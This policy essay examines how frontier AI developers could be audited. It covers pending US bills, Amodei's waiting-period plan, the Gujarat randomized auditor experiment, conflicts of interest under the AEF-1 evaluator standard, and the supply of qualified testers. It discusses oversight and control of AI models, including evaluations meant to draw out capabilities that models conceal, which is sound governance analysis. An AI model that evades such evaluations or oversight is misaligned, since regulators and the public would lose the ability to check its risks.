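Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. A new bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. The September accord was more ambitious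 than that position suggested, but still voluntary.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the first day of the new session, most of its duties would not apply until July 2028, 18 months later and six months after the Illinois audit requirement begins. At the pace METR reported in November, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. A regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, but Congress could require developers to keep complete test logs from the day the law passed, so that evaluators could later examine the period before the other duties applied.

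Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A judge could act before Congress does, but an order against OpenAI wouldn't bind its competitors.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November Amodei set out a legislative plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

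The waiting period is the most distinctive part because it would give testers time to assess a model before it changed the company's own research. METR needed eleven weeks to assess how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which would just fit within the waiting period. The SAFE AI Act addresses the same danger more broadly. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development.

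David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that an industry has shaped to its own advantage, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion.

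Sacks could also point to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately and Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A company that publicly asks for regulation but privately offers lawmakers a weak version deserves some suspicion.

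The charge applies less well to the November plan. A compulsory wait and a government veto over training would first restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and rivals could use the delay to catch up. Mowshowitz similarly argues that California's new bills put meaningful restrictions only on frontier laboratories and would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Lawmakers can also support outside testing without adopting Anthropic's wording, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have already gone further than the company's leaked draft.

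## What keeps an auditor independent and competent?

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but each developer will choose its auditor, pay it and decide whether to rehire it. The six companies in the White House accord are also choosing their own auditors. These auditors have a reason to please their clients, and they can do so without lying.

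Suppose the invented developer gave its model only one attempt at each hacking exercise. Its auditor could report that the testing was inadequate, or that more attempts would have increased confidence in the result. Both statements are accurate, but an auditor who hopes to be invited back next year may sincerely decide that the gentler one is fairer. METR has admitted that concern about future invitations affected how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face break-in.

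A developer can gain from choosing its auditor even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors disagree about how many test exercises a model must solve to count as dangerous, and set their thresholds at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. A model that solves 22 fails with three of them and passes with two. It has a 40% chance of passing if a lottery assigns the auditor, but is certain to pass if the developer can learn all five thresholds before choosing.

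### An experiment with 473 factories

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The scheme's existing safeguards required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred any firm from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

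The audit system still worked badly. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in one group carried on hiring their own auditors. For the other group, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
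- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

A 20% chance of a check is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If the checks are independent and an auditor invents ten readings, the engineers have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of repeating at least one of them.

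Towards the end, the engineers also took readings at plants that had hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
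| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors who made up a reading seem to have chosen one low enough to pass but not so low that it looked suspicious. Among the plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while the engineers found that 59% did.

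Fifteen audit firms worked for both groups in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two groups and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the plants with assigned auditors. The same firms reported more honestly when the client couldn't dismiss them and somebody was checking, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

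The factories then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their waste water. A few extreme readings account for part of this drop, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so a plant slightly over the limit had less reason to act.

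### How far does Gujarat apply to AI?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy, which suggests the bonus helped, but they gave it to every assigned auditor at once, so they had no group without it for comparison. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

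The check on auditors is the hardest part of the Gujarat approach to copy in full. There, two teams could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney. With AI, a second team could rerun the invented developer's 40 exercises and see whether the model solves about 12. But no measurement can show whether a threshold of 20 was sensible, so paying auditors for "accuracy" on that question would mean paying them to agree with whoever checked their work.

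Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. A lottery is much less useful if only two organisations can test a model for biological weapons risks and one of them already works for the developer. Gujarat's regulator had real power too, and in the year before the trial it cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of the plants. An honest audit changes a company's behaviour only if someone will act on it, and California's emergency office can't yet suspend a model.

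Still, the trial makes it hard to defend the Illinois arrangement on the grounds that auditors have professional standards and a reputation to protect, because Gujarat's auditors had both, as well as a limit on repeat business.

### Accountants and nuclear inspectors

The usual cautionary example from financial auditing is Arthur Andersen. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* describes how the firm audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients. The act also placed auditors under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

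Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors, though. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Accounting is therefore mainly useful to AI as an example of how to police auditors who have a conflict of interest.

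Credit ratings show that a conflict of interest can affect results even without a scandal. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Nuclear power is a better model for evaluators who work inside a company. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the AI industry's idea of "embedded evaluators" borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Resident inspectors work on site every day, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs them. The industry covers most of the commission's budget through compulsory fees, yet a plant can't choose its inspector or remove one for finding a fault. An AI evaluator who works on site at a company's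 invitation lacks that protection. The nuclear arrangement also shows that industry money needn't compromise an inspector if it goes through a body that the inspected company doesn't control.

### Who should choose the auditor, and who should pay?

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), written by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh and published by the Federation of American Scientists, makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat trial. It calls on Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies and assign the auditors. The invented developer would pay the clearinghouse and have to accept whichever qualified auditor it sent.

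The main weakness is that the fee is "opt-in", so a developer that expects an unflattering audit can stay out unless customers, insurers or a law make joining worthwhile. In Gujarat, by contrast, a factory had to use its assigned auditor.

Garcia and Singh prefer private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to party politics. But their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so an administration that wanted lenient audits could press it to accredit lenient auditors. A public lottery would at least make it hard to steer a particular auditor to a particular company.

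Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier developers pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The plan is modeled on steam-boiler inspection in Germany, where from the 1860s boiler owners jointly paid for associations of engineers, so no single owner employed the inspector. An industry can set up such a fund without waiting for a law. But if the developers also control it, they may all prefer undemanding auditors.

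For now, companies keep most of the control over outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member firms use them "where appropriate", to confirm claims or supplement their own expertise. This is a reasonable way to buy expert advice, but it can't protect the public from a company that decides an assessment isn't appropriate.

Cost is a weak objection to central funding. Brundage's group expects an AAL-2 audit to cost at least $1 million per company. At that minimum, auditing the six companies in the accord would cost $6 million a year, or about $7 million if a fifth of the work were repeated, as in Gujarat.

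Governments could also avoid the problem by having their own staff test models. The European think tank interface wants governments to expand their testing capabilities and use grants and competitions to build up private assessors. A developer can't dismiss a civil servant, but a government may have its own reasons to go easy on a model, for example if its army uses the model or its ministers have called the company a national champion. Private auditors who can publish their findings are a useful check on such leniency.

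### Licences, job offers and lawsuits

A public body can license auditors and remove bad ones, as several bills in Congress and California's new registry would allow. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also propose grades of certificate with endorsements for specialities, which makes sense because an expert on viruses may know little about network security. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence to expect of evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

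Until such bodies exist, evaluators mostly write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun using the standard, and SecureBio has added principles of its own. AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest.

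Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies a loophole in the standard's employment clause. The clause covers only staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses a tester who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman reports that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic around the time of the acceleration assessment, but the checklist still recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. To METR's credit, Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures.

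AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a developer's competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any influence over Goodfire's work. If it did, the assessment of OpenAI could be too harsh or could be leaked. American heart specialists have a sensible rule for such cases when they write treatment guidelines. Panel members with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendation.

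Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator. That seems right, and a better checklist wouldn't help much. To remove that influence, the developer would have to lose the power to withhold access.

The AI Evaluator Forum asks for more in its September letter than in AEF-1, at least in the clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes. It wants embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and to take no payment that depends on their findings. They should be able to talk directly to the company's board, and the company should have only a limited time to redact what they publish. They should also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and have funding they can count on after an unflattering report. These requests are sound, but for now companies meet them only by choice. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed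 to meet some of them.

Rotating auditors is less promising than it looks. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and auditors still had a strong reason to build a reputation for leniency with their next client. In AI, rotation would also lose knowledge that takes a long time to build. METR's investigators were still correcting mistakes on their third visit to OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. A long ban would exclude many people who know how to test these models, so a short ban combined with several years of disclosure, as at PNAS, would probably work better.

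Liability could make auditors more careful. Investors can sue a company's accountants over a negligent audit, and Andrew Freedman, who promotes private verification, wants verifiers to be held accountable for real-world outcomes. But a catastrophe, as defined by statute, can mean $1 billion in damage, and no small nonprofit could pay that or easily insure against it. If auditors had to bear the full loss, most would refuse the work or fill their reports with disclaimers. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. The invented developer's auditor would then be protected if it missed a well-hidden flaw, but could be held liable if it never asked for the logs.

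### Are there enough people who can do this?

Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations, some of which, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, mainly work on policy. OpenAI announced four embedded assessors, and one of them, METR, also has the deepest access at Anthropic. Britain, the United States and several other countries have government testing institutes, but UK AISI notes that France's institute recently wrote a guide to what evaluators should prioritise "when resources are limited".

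Commercial firms may fill part of the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai heads a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Such firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires. They are less likely to know how to elicit capabilities that a model doesn't readily show.

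Ordinary software auditing isn't enough preparation for auditing AI, because it assumes that the auditor can inspect the code, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance in general fragmented and largely ad hoc. Reputable organisations may therefore do quite different work under the same name. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise needed.

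Few auditors are needed. METR has six people with employee-like access at Anthropic. If each of the six companies in the accord took three teams of that size, that would take 108 people. But they would have to be able to build a hard hacking test or follow a model's reasoning through thousands of pages, and developers want to hire the same people. Developers can also offer them shares in the company, which a nonprofit can't.

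Some movement of staff between AI developers and auditors is useful, because a tester who has worked at OpenAI knows where to look for logs that could embarrass the company. But testers who expect to join a developer may hesitate to embarrass a likely employer. Public funding for testers' salaries would reduce this problem more than another disclosure form would.

Most independent evaluators now rely on philanthropy, which the Tech Policy Press plan calls unpredictable and insufficient. Bak-Coleman traces much of the money to effective altruism, a movement that directs donations to where it expects them to do the most good, and to billionaires and foundations with ties to the AI industry. Those ties create a conflict of interest that could lead evaluators to understate risks, while donors who fear an AI catastrophe could push them to overstate risks. Readers can't judge the direction of any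 bias without knowing who the donors are and what they own, and AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

Staying independent from developers is easier for organisations that have other work than for those that exist only to evaluate frontier models. Redwood Research, whose staff took part in the Hugging Face investigation, doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers. Losing them "would be a bummer but by no means an existential threat", according to *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*.

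### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

A clean report from a weak auditor may lead customers, investors and officials to stop asking questions. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cautions that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

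The usual reply is that new audit systems are always crude and improve as auditors learn from one another's mistakes and standards bodies write down what worked. In the meantime, even a crude audit may catch a missing log. Waiting for a perfect method would leave developers to assess themselves, perhaps for years.

Gujarat's scheme for auditing factories suggests that a weak system can be improved, but that practice alone may not improve it. When the trial began, the scheme had been running for 13 years, and auditors, factories and the regulator all agreed that its information was still unreliable. Where lenient auditors win the business, practice may teach auditors to be lenient. The scheme improved within two years once the researchers changed who hired the auditors and checked their work.

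In Gujarat, audit reports created limited false confidence because the regulator barely read them. An Illinois audit could mislead more people if a company quotes it in a sales pitch or a stock-market filing. Illinois could reduce that risk cheaply by requiring each report to state how much the auditor accepted without checking, and by paying a second team to repeat a randomly chosen part of the work and publish how often the two teams disagreed. Brundage and colleagues similarly want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' quality. With such a record, buyers could tell strict auditors from lenient ones, and a developer that always hired lenient auditors would have to explain its choice.
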